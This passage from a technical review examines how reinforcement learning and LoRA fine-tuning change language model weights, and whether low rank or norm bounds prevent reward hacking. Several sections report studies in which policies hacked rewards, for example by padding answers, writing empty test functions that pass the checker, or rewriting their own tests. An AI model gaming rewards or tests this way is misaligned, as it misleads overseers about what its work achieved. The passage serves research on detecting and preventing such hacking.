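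Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated DPO training while updating only the weights that had changed in the first run. The resulting model matched the fully trained one in 94% of its weights and averaged 41.9% on five reasoning tests, compared with 40.3% for the fully trained model.

The training data affected how many weights changed much more than the KL penalty did. Removing the penalty from a GRPO run lowered the share of unchanged weights only from 69.8% to 68.8%. Supervised training on answers sampled from the model itself left about 90% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on data unlike the model's own answers left about 7% unchanged.

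### How much of the sparsity is rounding?

Most of these systems run the model in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values differ by 0.4% to 0.8%. Rounding erases any change smaller than half that gap, which is about 0.00006 for a weight of 0.02. Adam, the standard optimizer, typically moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. At a common learning rate of 0.000001, the weight would need about 60 steps in the same direction before its bfloat16 value changed.

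Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights received a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the stored values did not change. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that fewer than 1% of weights changed between synchronizations in bfloat16, compared with 2.4% in a 16-bit format with finer spacing. This sparsity in the updates disappeared when Shenfeld and colleagues trained with 32-bit numbers, and task performance stayed the same. Zhu and colleagues removed most of the sparsity by raising the learning rate.

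This is strong evidence against Mukherjee and colleagues' interpretation that training leaves about 70% of the weights untouched. But the share of weights that look unchanged still shows how many moved very little. The optimizer usually keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, in which small steps accumulate, so a consistent push eventually changes the rounded value too. A weight that looks unchanged after thousands of steps has therefore moved by less than about 0.4% overall.

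Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding cannot explain where the visible changes occur. Five reinforcement learning runs from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, with different data and algorithms, changed similar sets of weights. In one middle layer, about 58% of the positions changed by either of two runs were changed by both, compared with about 43% expected by chance. The changes also tended to be less common at *principal weights*, the positions with the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of the matrix, and more common at weights close to zero. Rounding alone should produce part of this second pattern, because a small weight needs a smaller update to change its stored value.

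Rounding can also affect what the model learns. In *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, Gao and Gao (2026) trained a model on logic puzzles for one optimizer step at a learning rate of 0.000001. Accuracy rose from 17% to 84% when the model ran in 32-bit precision, but the bfloat16 copy remained at 19% through three steps. In ordinary runs, the bfloat16 copy that generates the training answers lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the master copy. Runs using a rounding method that does not systematically discard small updates scored 6.1 points higher on average across 25 pairs. Shenfeld and colleagues saw no such benefit from 32-bit training, so the effect probably depends on the task and the learning rate.

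### Singular values barely move

To measure damage to the pretrained structure, Zhu and colleagues calculated *spectral drift*,

‖σ(W) − σ(W0)‖ / ‖σ(W0)‖,

where σ(W) is the list of singular values of W. If training changed the singular values of diag(3, 1) to 3.1 and 0.9, for instance, the drift would be 4.5%. They also measured how far the subspaces spanned by the leading singular vectors had turned.

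Reinforcement learning left the weights' singular values nearly unchanged and rotated their leading subspaces only slightly, while supervised training changed both much more. These results come from an 8-billion-parameter model that went through supervised training and then reinforcement learning, a 1.5-billion-parameter model after a long reinforcement learning run, and a 14-billion-parameter model trained separately with each method. Singular values also stayed nearly unchanged in models trained to use tools, and in two Llama-3 models trained on preferences with DPO and SimPO.

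The 14-billion-parameter comparison is the best controlled, because the two versions started from the same base model and reached similar mathematics scores. However, supervised training changed 81% of the stored weights and reinforcement learning changed 32%, so the supervised version's larger drift could simply reflect a larger update.

Small updates also tend to preserve singular values, however training produced those updates. To first order, an update Δ changes the singular value σ_i by u_iᵀΔv_i, where u_i and v_i are the corresponding singular vectors. In a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, these changes depend on only 4,096 of the update's 16.8 million components. A small random update would therefore change the vector of singular values by only about 1/64 of the update's Frobenius norm. Nearly unchanged singular values are weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves the pretrained structure,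 unless they change less than they would under a random update of the same size.

Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, dispute the contrast between reinforcement learning and supervised training. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a card game, first with supervision and then with PPO. In the first attention layer of the Llama model, both stages changed the singular values by at most about 0.005. Both turned the singular vectors by similar amounts, 25 to 30 degrees for the leading vectors, rising to nearly 90 degrees for the weakest. Restoring the directions of the strongest 20% of singular vectors recovered 70% to 80% of the models' performance under changed game rules, so directions seemed to matter more than singular values.

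Jin and colleagues' paper is an unfinished draft with editing notes still in the text. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) also reports negligible changes in singular values after both kinds of training, but its description is so similar to theirs that it probably covers the same experiments. The amount of supervised training might explain the disagreement with Zhu and colleagues. Jin and colleagues trained for about a thousand steps on one game, while Zhu and colleagues' supervised models had learned from much broader collections of mathematics and code.

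### What the three-part account proves

Zhu and colleagues explain their results with three "gates". First, each reinforcement learning step changes the policy by only a small KL divergence. Second, the geometry of the pretrained model steers that step away from the strongest singular directions. Third, bfloat16 hides the smallest changes, which makes the update look sparse.

Their mathematics covers the first part and some of its consequences. Suppose one step has a KL divergence of at most K, and the curvature of the KL divergence is at least μ in the directions that the step uses. For small K, the update then satisfies

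‖Δ‖_F ≤ √(2K/μ), approximately.

The Weyl and Wedin bounds use this to limit how far the singular values and leading subspaces can move. With K = 0.001, the update's norm is at most 0.045 if μ = 1, but the limit rises to 4.5 if μ = 0.0001. Zhu and colleagues consider the curvature too expensive to compute for large reasoning models, so the theorem does not predict how much a real layer will change.

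The theorem also applies to only one step at a time, and the steps can add up. Zhu and colleagues found that divergence from the starting model rose steadily in a run without a KL penalty. The proof does not show that reinforcement learning avoids the strongest directions, since a supervised update of the same norm would satisfy the same bounds on the spectrum. Zhu and colleagues base that claim on measurements and on an experiment in which they rotated the weights without changing what the model computes.

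The experiment used two matrices in an attention layer, the value matrix V and the output matrix O. Multiplying both by the same rotation R leaves their combined effect unchanged:

(VR)(OR)ᵀ = VRRᵀOᵀ = VOᵀ.

Zhu and colleagues rotated two layers of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in this way, and in one of them also reordered the attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning and compared the positions of the changed weights with those from an ordinary run. The positions overlapped strongly in the other layers, but in the two modified layers the overlap was at chance level.

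They conclude that the pretrained geometry determines where updates occur. But the rotation keeps every singular value of V and O and changes only the individual entries, so the result shows that the positions of the updates depend on those entries, not that the singular structure steers learning. Reordering the heads is even less informative, because it would move the changes to different positions even if the model learned the same thing. A better test would undo the rotation and reordering before comparing the updates.

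Training each half of the weights separately provides more direct evidence. After 320 steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 53.8% on four mathematics tests when only the principal half could change, 55.4% when only the other half could, and 57.4% when all weights could. The non-principal half had a similar advantage after 500 steps. Reinforcement learning seems to benefit more from changes outside the principal weights, but the difference is modest.

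### Closeness in behaviour

Shenfeld and colleagues look for the explanation in the model's behaviour. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Reinforcement learning improved performance on each new task with almost no loss on older benchmarks, while supervised training improved accuracy on the new tasks but lowered scores on the older benchmarks.

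To find the cause, the paper compared four training objectives on the science questions. GRPO and a simpler method that reinforces only correct answers trained on answers sampled from the current policy, while supervised training and SimPO used fixed answers. The methods that sampled from the policy reached the same accuracy as the other two with a smaller KL divergence and less forgetting. SimPO behaved like supervised training, although it also learns from rejected answers. Standard DPO trains on fixed pairs too, so results from reinforcement learning may not carry over to it.

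They also prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training with rewards of either 0 or 1 converges to the policy closest to the starting one in KL divergence, among all policies that always earn the reward. One condition is that any mixture of two allowed policies is itself allowed, which neural networks do not generally satisfy.

Even where the theorem holds, the closest solution can be a reward hack. Suppose a model initially answers correctly 10% of the time, uses a trick that fools the checker 30% of the time, and fails otherwise. The closest policy that always earns the reward keeps the same ratio of correct answers to tricks, so it answers correctly 25% of the time and uses the trick 75% of the time. Its divergence from the initial model is 0.92 nats, compared with 2.3 nats for a policy that always answers correctly. A preference for small behavioural changes therefore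 favours the trick when the starting model uses it more often than it solves the task.

### An intact spectrum does not prevent reward hacking

If reinforcement learning barely changes the spectrum and policies still learn to hack their rewards, preserving the spectrum cannot be enough to prevent hacking. However, the evidence for these two premises comes from different runs. Zhu and colleagues measured their models' weights but did not test whether the models exploited their rewards.

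No published study appears to have measured spectral drift in a training run known to have produced reward hacking. The closest is *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tracked the leading directions of the update Δ rather than the singular values of W. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) measured activations, not weights, and found that the directions representing three concepts hardly changed in models that learned to rewrite their own tests.

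The conclusion holds even without that measurement. In the earlier example of a reward model that favours length, a rotation of about one degree doubled the length of the answers without changing any singular value. A real model's behaviour can also change greatly with almost no spectral drift. Gao and Gao raised accuracy by 67 points with a single optimizer step. Under Miahi and Belilovsky's worst-case bound, Adam can move a weight by at most about ten times the learning rate in one step, so in a 2,048 by 2,048 layer that step could not have moved any singular value by more than about 0.02. The model learned to solve puzzles, but a constraint on singular values would not distinguish this from learning an exploit.

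*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues more generally that the distance a policy moves can put an upper bound on the error, but that the exploits it finds depend on which behaviours it can reach and how effectively training searches them.

Measuring the spectrum in hacking runs would still be useful. If hacking consistently caused more spectral drift than honest learning, developers could use drift as a warning sign, and a spectral constraint might slow the hacking. If it did not, any protection from a rotation method would have to come from the other updates the method excludes.

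The nearly intact spectra are also compatible with the rise in hyperspherical energy that Yang and colleagues reported under DPO, because energy can change while the singular values stay the same, as in the earlier 45-degree example. An increase in energy can be small relative to the total. A layer with 4,096 neurons in nearly perpendicular directions has an energy of about 12 million, so an increase of 1,000 would be less than 0.01%.

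Yang and colleagues also used one dataset for supervised training and another for DPO, which could make their runs more like those in which Mukherjee and colleagues found that DPO changed most of the weights. The SimPO model whose spectrum stayed nearly intact had a sparse update, in which Mukherjee and colleagues counted 86.5% of the weights as unchanged. Neither group reports both energy and singular values for the same DPO run.

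## Low-rank updates: LoRA in reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning already leaves a layer's singular values almost unchanged, so a method that preserves them adds little protection. LoRA instead limits the number of directions in which a layer can change. Developers use it mainly to save memory, but an early PPO experiment suggested that it might also make the KL penalty unnecessary.

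### PPO without a KL penalty

*Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation…* (Sun, Gupta and Iyyer, 2023) describes training LLaMA 7B with PPO, using rank-8 LoRA on the attention matrices. The experiments used AlpacaFarm, a public test bed in which language models replace human raters. These simulated raters compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. AlpacaFarm's developers had already released a PPO model with all its weights trained.

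| Training | Penalty | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 37.0% |
| PPO, all weights | Clamped KL | 46.7% |
| PPO, LoRA | Clamped KL | 47.5% |
| PPO, LoRA | None | 48.2% |
| PPO, LoRA | Jensen-Shannon | 49.8% |

The clamped penalty counts only tokens that are more likely under the policy than under the reference model. The Jensen-Shannon penalty compares each of the two models with their average.

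Dropping the penalty did not hurt performance. The penalty is meant to keep the policy away from answers that the reward model scores too highly, and Sun and colleagues suspected that LoRA has a similar effect. LoRA freezes most of the network, including the feed-forward layers, which they think discourages large departures from the reference model.

Testing this idea requires full fine-tuning without the penalty, which Sun and colleagues lacked the hardware to run. If a model trained that way had also won about 48% of comparisons, the penalty would have been unnecessary in such a short run. The LoRA win rates in the table come from step 100, and the longest runs they analysed had 180 steps. The released PPO model had trained for the equivalent of 40 steps.

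Their measurements also show that LoRA did not keep the policy close to its starting point. By step 180, the unpenalized policy's KL divergence was six times that of the policy with the standard KL penalty. Rank-8 policies can also over-optimize, since win rates across all the LoRA runs were highest at a divergence of about 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token, or 10 to 24 nats for a 200-token answer, and fell beyond that.

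LoRA multiplies its update by α/r, where r is the rank and α is a constant that the developer chooses. Lowering α from 64 to 1 at the same rank reduced the win rate by about six points, so rank alone does not determine how strongly LoRA restricts training.

### How little capacity reinforcement learning needs

Later experiments showed that low rank reduces useful capacity by less than the parameter counts suggest. In Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on two standard sets of problems and Qwen3-8B on a larger, harder one. They tuned the learning rate separately for each setting and found that LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning.

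They had expected this result because each reward carries so little information. A policy gradient update multiplies the gradient of an answer's log-probability by the answer's *advantage*, which measures how much better it scored than expected. Only the advantage depends on the reward function, so the information one answer provides about that function is at most the entropy of its advantage. For a right-or-wrong reward, this limit is highest, at about one bit, when the policy succeeds half the time. It falls to 0.08 bits when the policy succeeds 1% of the time and to zero when it never succeeds.

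In one run, Llama answered about 10,000 problems 32 times each, which yields at most 320,000 bits of reward information. A rank-1 adapter for this model has 3 million parameters, and earlier experiments suggest that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter. The adapter could therefore hold almost 20 times as much information as the rewards supplied.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found a similar concentration after full training. They kept only the largest singular component of the finished update to each matrix and rescaled it to the size of the full update. On average, the resulting models reached 99% of the fully trained models' accuracy. That figure overstates how much of the improvement comes from one direction, because it includes accuracy the model had before training. If training raises accuracy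 from 60% to 80%, the untrained model already has 75% of the final accuracy, and a model at 79.2% has 99% of it but only 96% of the gain. The full run may also have needed other directions during training, so this experiment doesn't show that rank-1 training would have succeeded.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, pushed the number of trained parameters far below rank-1 LoRA. Their method, TinyLoRA, computes

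W = W0 + UΣ(v_1P_1 + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ,

where U, Σ and V hold the leading singular vectors and values of W0, and the P_i are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers v_1 to v_u, which many layers can share. With 13 shared numbers, training can only choose how far to move along 13 fixed directions, although each direction changes weights throughout the network.

On GSM8K, TinyLoRA raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 76% to 91% by training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning. Supervised training of the same number of parameters reached 83%. A separate experiment used harder training problems and averaged the results over six mathematics tests.

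| Trained parameters | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40.3% |
| 13 | 50.1% |
| 196 | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 54.6% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% |

Training 13 parameters thus produced two thirds of the improvement from full training. The GSM8K gain is less certain, because the same untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K in the second experiment, not 76%. Against that baseline, the 13-parameter model gained only 3.6 points. The baselines come from different evaluations, so part of the larger gain may be due to learning the expected answer format.

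Small updates can also work in supervised training. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (Ward, Riechers and Shai, 2025), a rank-1 LoRA trained on 1,000 worked solutions recovered 73% to 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning in a 32-billion-parameter model. But rank-8 adapters consistently failed to learn to reason in *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti), which trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters for less than a day on one GPU. The larger models in the other experiments probably had more of this skill before training.

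### An adapter that can hold a skill can hold an exploit

The information argument applies to the proxy reward, because that is what training optimizes. It therefore gives no reason to expect a small adapter to learn the intended task without also learning to exploit a flaw in the proxy.

Many exploits also take less information to specify than the task does, because padding an answer or writing a fake test can work on every prompt, while solving a mathematics problem takes a different sequence of steps each time. Selecting one such strategy from a thousand already available to the model takes about 10 bits, and TinyLoRA's 13 numbers, at 16 bits each, hold 208 bits. TinyLoRA's fixed directions might happen not to produce the exploit, but ordinary rank-1 LoRA learns its direction during training, and in the earlier example a rank-1 change to the last layer was enough to double the answer length.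 A small adapter would be less likely to learn an exploit made up of thousands of unrelated reward-model quirks, each useful on only a few prompts.

LoRA-trained policies have learned to hack their rewards. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO and rank-32 LoRA to test defences against hacking. The runs used a small KL penalty and lasted 400 steps on coding problems and 200 on a biography task, where hacking appeared much earlier.

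*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) used the same model and rank for 200 updates in a deliberately hackable coding task. The policy earned 3 points if its code passed the real tests, and also if a test function it had written ran without an error. An empty test function therefore earned as many points as a correct program. Neither experiment varied the rank, so they do not show whether a policy with a smaller adapter would have hacked later or less often.

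Adapters may be more useful for removing exploits than for preventing them. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) trained a policy so that hacking behaviour concentrated in one of its adapters. The trained policy hacked by writing trivial tests in up to 38% of its attempts, and removing that adapter cut all types of hacking to nearly zero. The policy still did better at the intended task than the starting model. This protection came from routing the hacking into a removable adapter, which requires a way to detect at least some of the hacks during training.

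A rank-1 adapter is also easier to inspect, because for each token, each adapted matrix adds one fixed vector scaled by a single number. Ward and colleagues recorded all 448 of these numbers and found that about 22% of them responded to one clear feature of the text, such as a mathematical symbol. Their attempts to change the model's behaviour through these vectors were inconclusive, so it is unclear how reliably this method would expose an exploit.

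### Does a lower rank keep the policy closer?

Even if a small adapter can hold an exploit, it might change the policy more slowly. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*. They trained three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, for 300 steps on GSM8K, using ranks from 4 to 128, with and without a KL penalty.

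KL divergence rose with rank in all three models, and was about ten times higher at ranks of 64 or more than at ranks of 16 or less. In a separate comparison on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, rank-16 LoRA stayed at least ten times closer to the reference model than full fine-tuning, with or without a penalty. Without the penalty, the reward under full fine-tuning fell to zero, while the rank-16 model kept a reward of just under 4. With the penalty, full fine-tuning ended with a reward of 3.

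This is the control that was missing in 2023, and it supports the idea that LoRA stabilizes training. However, Rottman and colleagues report only one learning rate, 0.000005. The best rate for full fine-tuning is about a tenth of LoRA's, so if both methods used the reported rate, it was much higher relative to the best rate for full fine-tuning than for LoRA. A lower rate might then have prevented the collapse without any limit on rank. They also ran each setting only once.

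They support the experiment with a theorem about a single layer. To first order, the KL divergence is at most μe^μ, with

μ = √(rk) · (‖B_0‖₂‖ΔA‖₂ + ‖A_0‖₂‖ΔB‖₂).

Here k is the number of inputs, A_0 and B_0 are the adapter's starting matrices, and ΔA and ΔB are the changes to them. The bound grows with √r, and Rottman and colleagues give this as the reason low rank limits drift.

That factor comes from an unnecessary step in the proof. To bound the length of a vector Mv, the proof uses the Frobenius norm of M and then replaces it with √r times the spectral norm. But ‖Mv‖ ≤ ‖M‖₂‖v‖ holds for a matrix of any rank, so the √r can be dropped. Rank then matters only through the sizes of the matrices and their changes. The theorem also assumes that both matrices start with random entries, while standard LoRA starts B at zero.

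Update size is a more likely explanation. An adapter of rank r is a sum of r rank-1 terms. Dividing by r turns the sum into an average, so the first update has the same expected size at every rank, and Thinking Machines Lab found nearly identical early learning curves for different ranks. Without this division, or with an α that grows with r, a larger rank gives a larger update at the same learning rate. Rottman and colleagues' paper does not state a scaling factor, so the effect of the number of directions cannot be separated from the effect of training speed in their experiment.

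The accuracy figures fit this explanation. Without a KL penalty, Gemma's GSM8K accuracy rose with every increase in rank, from 48.2% at rank 4 to 52.3% at rank 128. The low-rank policies stayed closer to the reference model and also learned less, as they would at an earlier point on the same curve. The pattern is weaker in the other two models, where accuracy changed by less than two points across ranks. The experiment had no independent measure of true reward during training, so it cannot show whether the low-rank policies hacked the reward less.

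### Sudden collapse at high rank

Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, report a much sharper effect of rank. They trained the base version of Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 5,399 hard mathematics problems, without supervised fine-tuning or a KL penalty. Accuracy was 79.3% at rank 1, 77.3% at rank 32 and 73.1% at rank 64. It dropped to 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256.

They call this *rank collapse*. Larger batches, which average out some of the noise in each update, did not prevent it. All the runs made one pass through the data, so larger batches also meant fewer steps.

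| Rank | Batch of 64 (674 steps) | Batch of 128 (337 steps) | Batch of 256 (168 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 78.1% | 64.0% | 20.3% |
| 64 | 73.1% | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| 128 | 4.7% | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| 256 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 3.5% |

The results for ranks 64 and 256 were almost the same with a second random seed. Sampling 16 answers per problem instead of 8 raised the result for rank 256 only to 6.6%.

It is unclear whether extra capacity caused the collapse by allowing reward hacking. An earlier abstract of Kazakov and Javat's *Structure Over Scale* attributed the collapse to "degenerate solutions" that satisfy the reward without coherent reasoning, but the November 2026 version drops that explanation. The reward made such solutions possible, since a policy could earn up to 0.75 points for correct formatting and only 1 for a correct answer. But the training curves for the largest batch show only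 accuracy, so we can't tell whether the collapsed policies were earning the formatting points. At that batch size, the policies with ranks of 64 and above never began to improve, whereas an over-optimized policy usually improves first.

The full fine-tuning result is the best evidence against capacity as the cause of the collapse. Full fine-tuning trains far more parameters than rank-256 LoRA, yet it reached 77.3% in the main comparison and averaged 73.2% over three seeds. *LoRA Without Regret* also reports no collapse at rank 128 with the same base model and problems from the same collection, after tuning the learning rate for each rank. Kazakov and Javat used one learning rate throughout and acknowledge that tuning it could move the boundary. The collapse therefore looks like a failure of optimization, although Kazakov and Javat used the usual α/r scaling, which should make the first steps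 similar at every rank.

They argue that adapters with more structure are more stable, but only part of their evidence supports this. DoRA, which trains lengths and directions separately, scored 75.0% at rank 64, close to LoRA's 73.1%, but they did not test DoRA at the ranks where LoRA collapsed. QuanTA, which builds a high-rank update from a network of small tensors, provides better evidence. With the largest batches, it reached 65.8%, more than three times the accuracy of rank-8 LoRA.

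The number of directions that training actually used does not predict the collapse either. Kazakov and Javat measured each update's *effective rank*, which is high when the update spreads evenly over many singular directions. It was 13.8 for the successful rank-64 model, 9.7 for the collapsed rank-128 model and 18.0 for the collapsed rank-256 model.

### Forgetting and new singular directions

The usual argument that LoRA preserves a model's existing abilities comes from supervised training. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning, and Morris and colleagues cite it as evidence that low-rank updates preserve the base model's knowledge. Early stopping would also reduce both learning and forgetting, so a fair test has to compare LoRA and full fine-tuning at equal performance on the new task.

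Sun and colleagues came closer to such a comparison in PPO. They asked each model to write short biographies of 183 people and measured the share of stated facts that a reference source supported. The share was 39.7% after SFT, 34.5% for the PPO model with all weights trained, and 39.4% for the LoRA model with the clamped penalty. But that LoRA model wrote much shorter biographies than the fully trained model, and stating more facts gives a model more chances to be wrong. The LoRA model without a penalty stated nearly as many facts per biography as the fully trained model (34 against 37) and still scored 38.4%, so length probably explains only part of LoRA's advantage. The training of these two models also differed in other ways, including the number of steps.

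Low-rank updates can also create intruder dimensions, which Shuttleworth and colleagues drew attention to. These are new leading singular directions that appear in the weights when an update is strong enough. Cai and colleagues found that full reinforcement learning produced updates 10 to 100 times smaller than supervised training did, which suggests that reinforcement learning would create fewer intruder dimensions. LoRA's higher learning rate and smaller number of directions could offset some of that advantage.

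PiSSA and MiLoRA are LoRA variants designed for supervised training. PiSSA starts its adapters from the strongest singular directions of the pretrained layer, and MiLoRA starts from the weakest. *GeoRA* (Zhang, Shi et al., 2026) reports that both led to spectral collapse and unstable training when applied directly to reinforcement learning. Low rank alone is therefore not enough to keep training stable, because the choice of starting directions also matters.

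### Rank under a flawed reward

Testing whether low rank reduces over-optimization requires a flawed reward, several ranks and a separate measure of true reward. *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford course report by Gernitis, has all three. Gernitis trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 100 GRPO steps at five LoRA ranks and with full fine-tuning, with three seeds for each. All runs had a KL penalty.

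One reward checked the final answer, and another came from a reward model that scored each line of reasoning for plausibility without seeing the correct answer. The training algorithm summed these scores over the remaining lines, so writing more lines could earn more reward. Gernitis tracked true accuracy on 100 held-out problems, which the untrained model solved 37.5% of the time.

| Rank | Answer reward: final accuracy | Line reward: peak accuracy | Line reward: final accuracy |
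|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 46.7% | About 0 |
| 4 | 46.7% | 50.0% | About 0 |
| 16 | 52.7% | 45.7% | About 0 |
| 64 | 53.7% | 48.3% | About 0 |
| 256 | 54.7% | 51.0% | About 0 |
| All weights | 55.3% | 48.3% | About 0 |

At every rank, accuracy under the line reward peaked between steps 20 and 40 and fell to zero by steps 60 to 80. The policies wrote more and more lines until they hit the length limit, and stopped giving final answers. With only 100 test problems, the differences between the peaks are within the noise. Rank-1 LoRA therefore neither reduced over-optimization nor noticeably delayed it, even though it matched full fine-tuning under the answer reward.

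This is a small student project, and its flawed reward was unusually disruptive. Summing the line scores made the advantages vary about nine times as much as in the stable runs, and this acted like a much higher learning rate. Gernitis found that this spike came around step 28, well before the answers reached the length limit. Rank might matter more with a subtler flaw that takes thousands of steps to exploit.

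*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* uses a calculation to illustrate when a restricted policy would help. It compares two policies for choosing among five possible answers, one that can give them any probabilities and one that has a single adjustable parameter. The starting policy has a true reward of 0.31.

When the proxy overrated two rare bad answers, the flexible policy's true reward rose to 0.67 and then fell to 0.40, while the restricted policy ended at 0.60. The restriction avoided most of the decline, but stopping the flexible policy's training at its peak would have given a higher true reward. When the proxy overrated an answer that was already common, the restricted policy could exploit the flaw, and its true reward fell to 0.04. Low rank would protect a language model in the same way only if the exploit needed more directions than the adapter has. Padding an answer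 with extra lines evidently needs no more than one direction per layer.

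## Bounding the size of the update

A norm bound limits how far the weights can move, however long training lasts, which a limit on rank does not do. Developers can impose the bound with a penalty, a correction after each step, or an update formula that cannot exceed it.

### Penalty, projection and parametrization

The penalty adds the squared distance from the pretrained weights to the training loss L:

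L(W) + (λ/2) · ‖W − W0‖_F².

At each step, the penalty pulls the weights back towards W0 with a strength of λ times their distance from it. Training settles where this pull balances the loss gradient, at ‖Δ‖_F = ‖∇L‖_F/λ. With λ = 0.1, the layer settles at a distance of 0.5 if the gradient norm there is 0.05, and at 5 if it is 0.5. The penalty therefore sets no fixed limit on the distance, and a flaw that raises the proxy steeply enough can outweigh it.

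Projection does set a fixed limit. After each step, training shrinks any update that has grown too long:

Δ ← Δ · min(1, δ/‖Δ‖_F).

Limiting the spectral norm instead means computing the singular values of Δ and reducing any that exceed δ to δ. With δ = 0.1, the Frobenius projection shrinks both entries of diag(0.3, 0.05) to give diag(0.099, 0.016), while the spectral projection shrinks only the larger one and gives diag(0.1, 0.05). Computing singular values after every step is too slow for a large model.

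A parametrization avoids the correction by computing the update from unconstrained parameters. For a single weight, Δ = δ·sin(2t) always lies between −δ and δ, and t can be chosen to give any value in that range. An ordinary optimizer can adjust t without a penalty or projection.

### Norm-bounded LoRA

Wang and colleagues extend this idea to matrices in NB-LoRA. Since sin(2t) = 2·sin(t)·cos(t), they replace the sine and cosine with matrices B and A:

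Δ = 2BSA, where AAᵀ + BᵀB = I and S = diag(s_1, …, s_r).

The condition on A and B is the matrix form of cos² + sin² = 1. The numbers s_1 ≥ … ≥ s_r each limit one singular value of the update. A version of the Cayley map computes A and B from two unconstrained matrices of the same sizes as those in ordinary LoRA.

The bound follows from a matrix form of the inequality 2xy ≤ x² + y². Applying it to X = BS^(1/2) and Y = S^(1/2)A gives

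σ_j(Δ) = 2σ_j(XY) ≤ σ_j(XᵀX + YYᵀ) = σ_j(S^(1/2)(BᵀB + AAᵀ)S^(1/2)) = s_j.

Setting every s_j to δ bounds the spectral norm, while fixing their sum at δ bounds the *nuclear norm*, the sum of the singular values.

NB-LoRA can also reach every matrix of rank r or less whose singular values are within the limits. Such a matrix has the form UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold its singular vectors and Σ its singular values σ_j. If each angle t_j satisfies sin(2t_j) = σ_j/s_j, then A = diag(cos t_j)Vᵀ and B = U·diag(sin t_j) satisfy the condition and give 2BSA = U·diag(s_j·sin 2t_j)·Vᵀ = UΣVᵀ. For a singular value of 0.05 under a limit of 0.1, the angle is 15 degrees. The Cayley map misses some pairs of A and B, but reversing the sign of a row of A and the matching column of B leaves Δ unchanged. Wang and colleagues prove that some choice of signs always gives a pair the map can reach.

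This full coverage helps in practice. DeLoRA, an earlier method, can guarantee the same Frobenius limit but reaches only part of the ball and starts at its edge. Under a limit of 10, DeLoRA's updates grew to a norm of only about 2.5, and NB-LoRA scored about 10% higher.

The clearest benefit in language models is that training still works at high learning rates. Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-70B on worked solutions to math problems and tested it on GSM8K.

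| Method | Learning rate 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 86.2% | 86.2% | Failed |
| PiSSA | 83.6% | 79.0% | 41.8% |
| NB-LoRA | 87.1% | 85.4% | 83.3% |

The bound matters much less when the learning rate is well chosen. Across three smaller models and two kinds of task, the best scores averaged 52.3% for NB-LoRA and 51.6% for LoRA. The collapses at high LoRA rank described earlier looked like failures of optimization, so a norm bound might prevent some of them without making the reward any harder to exploit.

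To measure forgetting, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, to read house numbers. With LoRA, DoRA and PiSSA, accuracy on ImageNet fell from about 80% to less than 10%. NB-LoRA, with the update's nuclear norm limited to 10% of the pretrained matrix's, kept ImageNet accuracy high throughout training and learned the new task about as well. With the three unbounded methods, ImageNet accuracy collapsed before accuracy on house numbers had levelled off, so stopping them early could not have matched NB-LoRA's result.

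The size of that benefit may depend on the settings. The adapters used a default learning rate of 0.005, ten times the rate for full fine-tuning, and most of the competing methods were very sensitive to such choices. A 10% limit on the nuclear norm is also loose for a low-rank update. In a layer with 768 equal singular values, a rank-16 update within this limit could have singular values almost five times as large as the layer's own.

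### A limit taken from the pretrained spectrum

A fixed δ may be loose for one layer and tight for another. SCLoRA (Wi and Park, *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*) instead sets each layer's limit from a chosen quantile of that layer's pretrained singular values. It represents the update as U·diag(s_1, …, s_r)·Vᵀ and trains all three factors. After each step it clips every s_n to the range from 0 to the limit, so it doesn't need a new singular value decomposition. The s_n are the update's true singular values only if the columns of U and of V are perpendicular and have length 1. SCLoRA encourages this with a penalty but doesn't guarantee it, so its bound is approximate, unlike NB-LoRA's exact bound.

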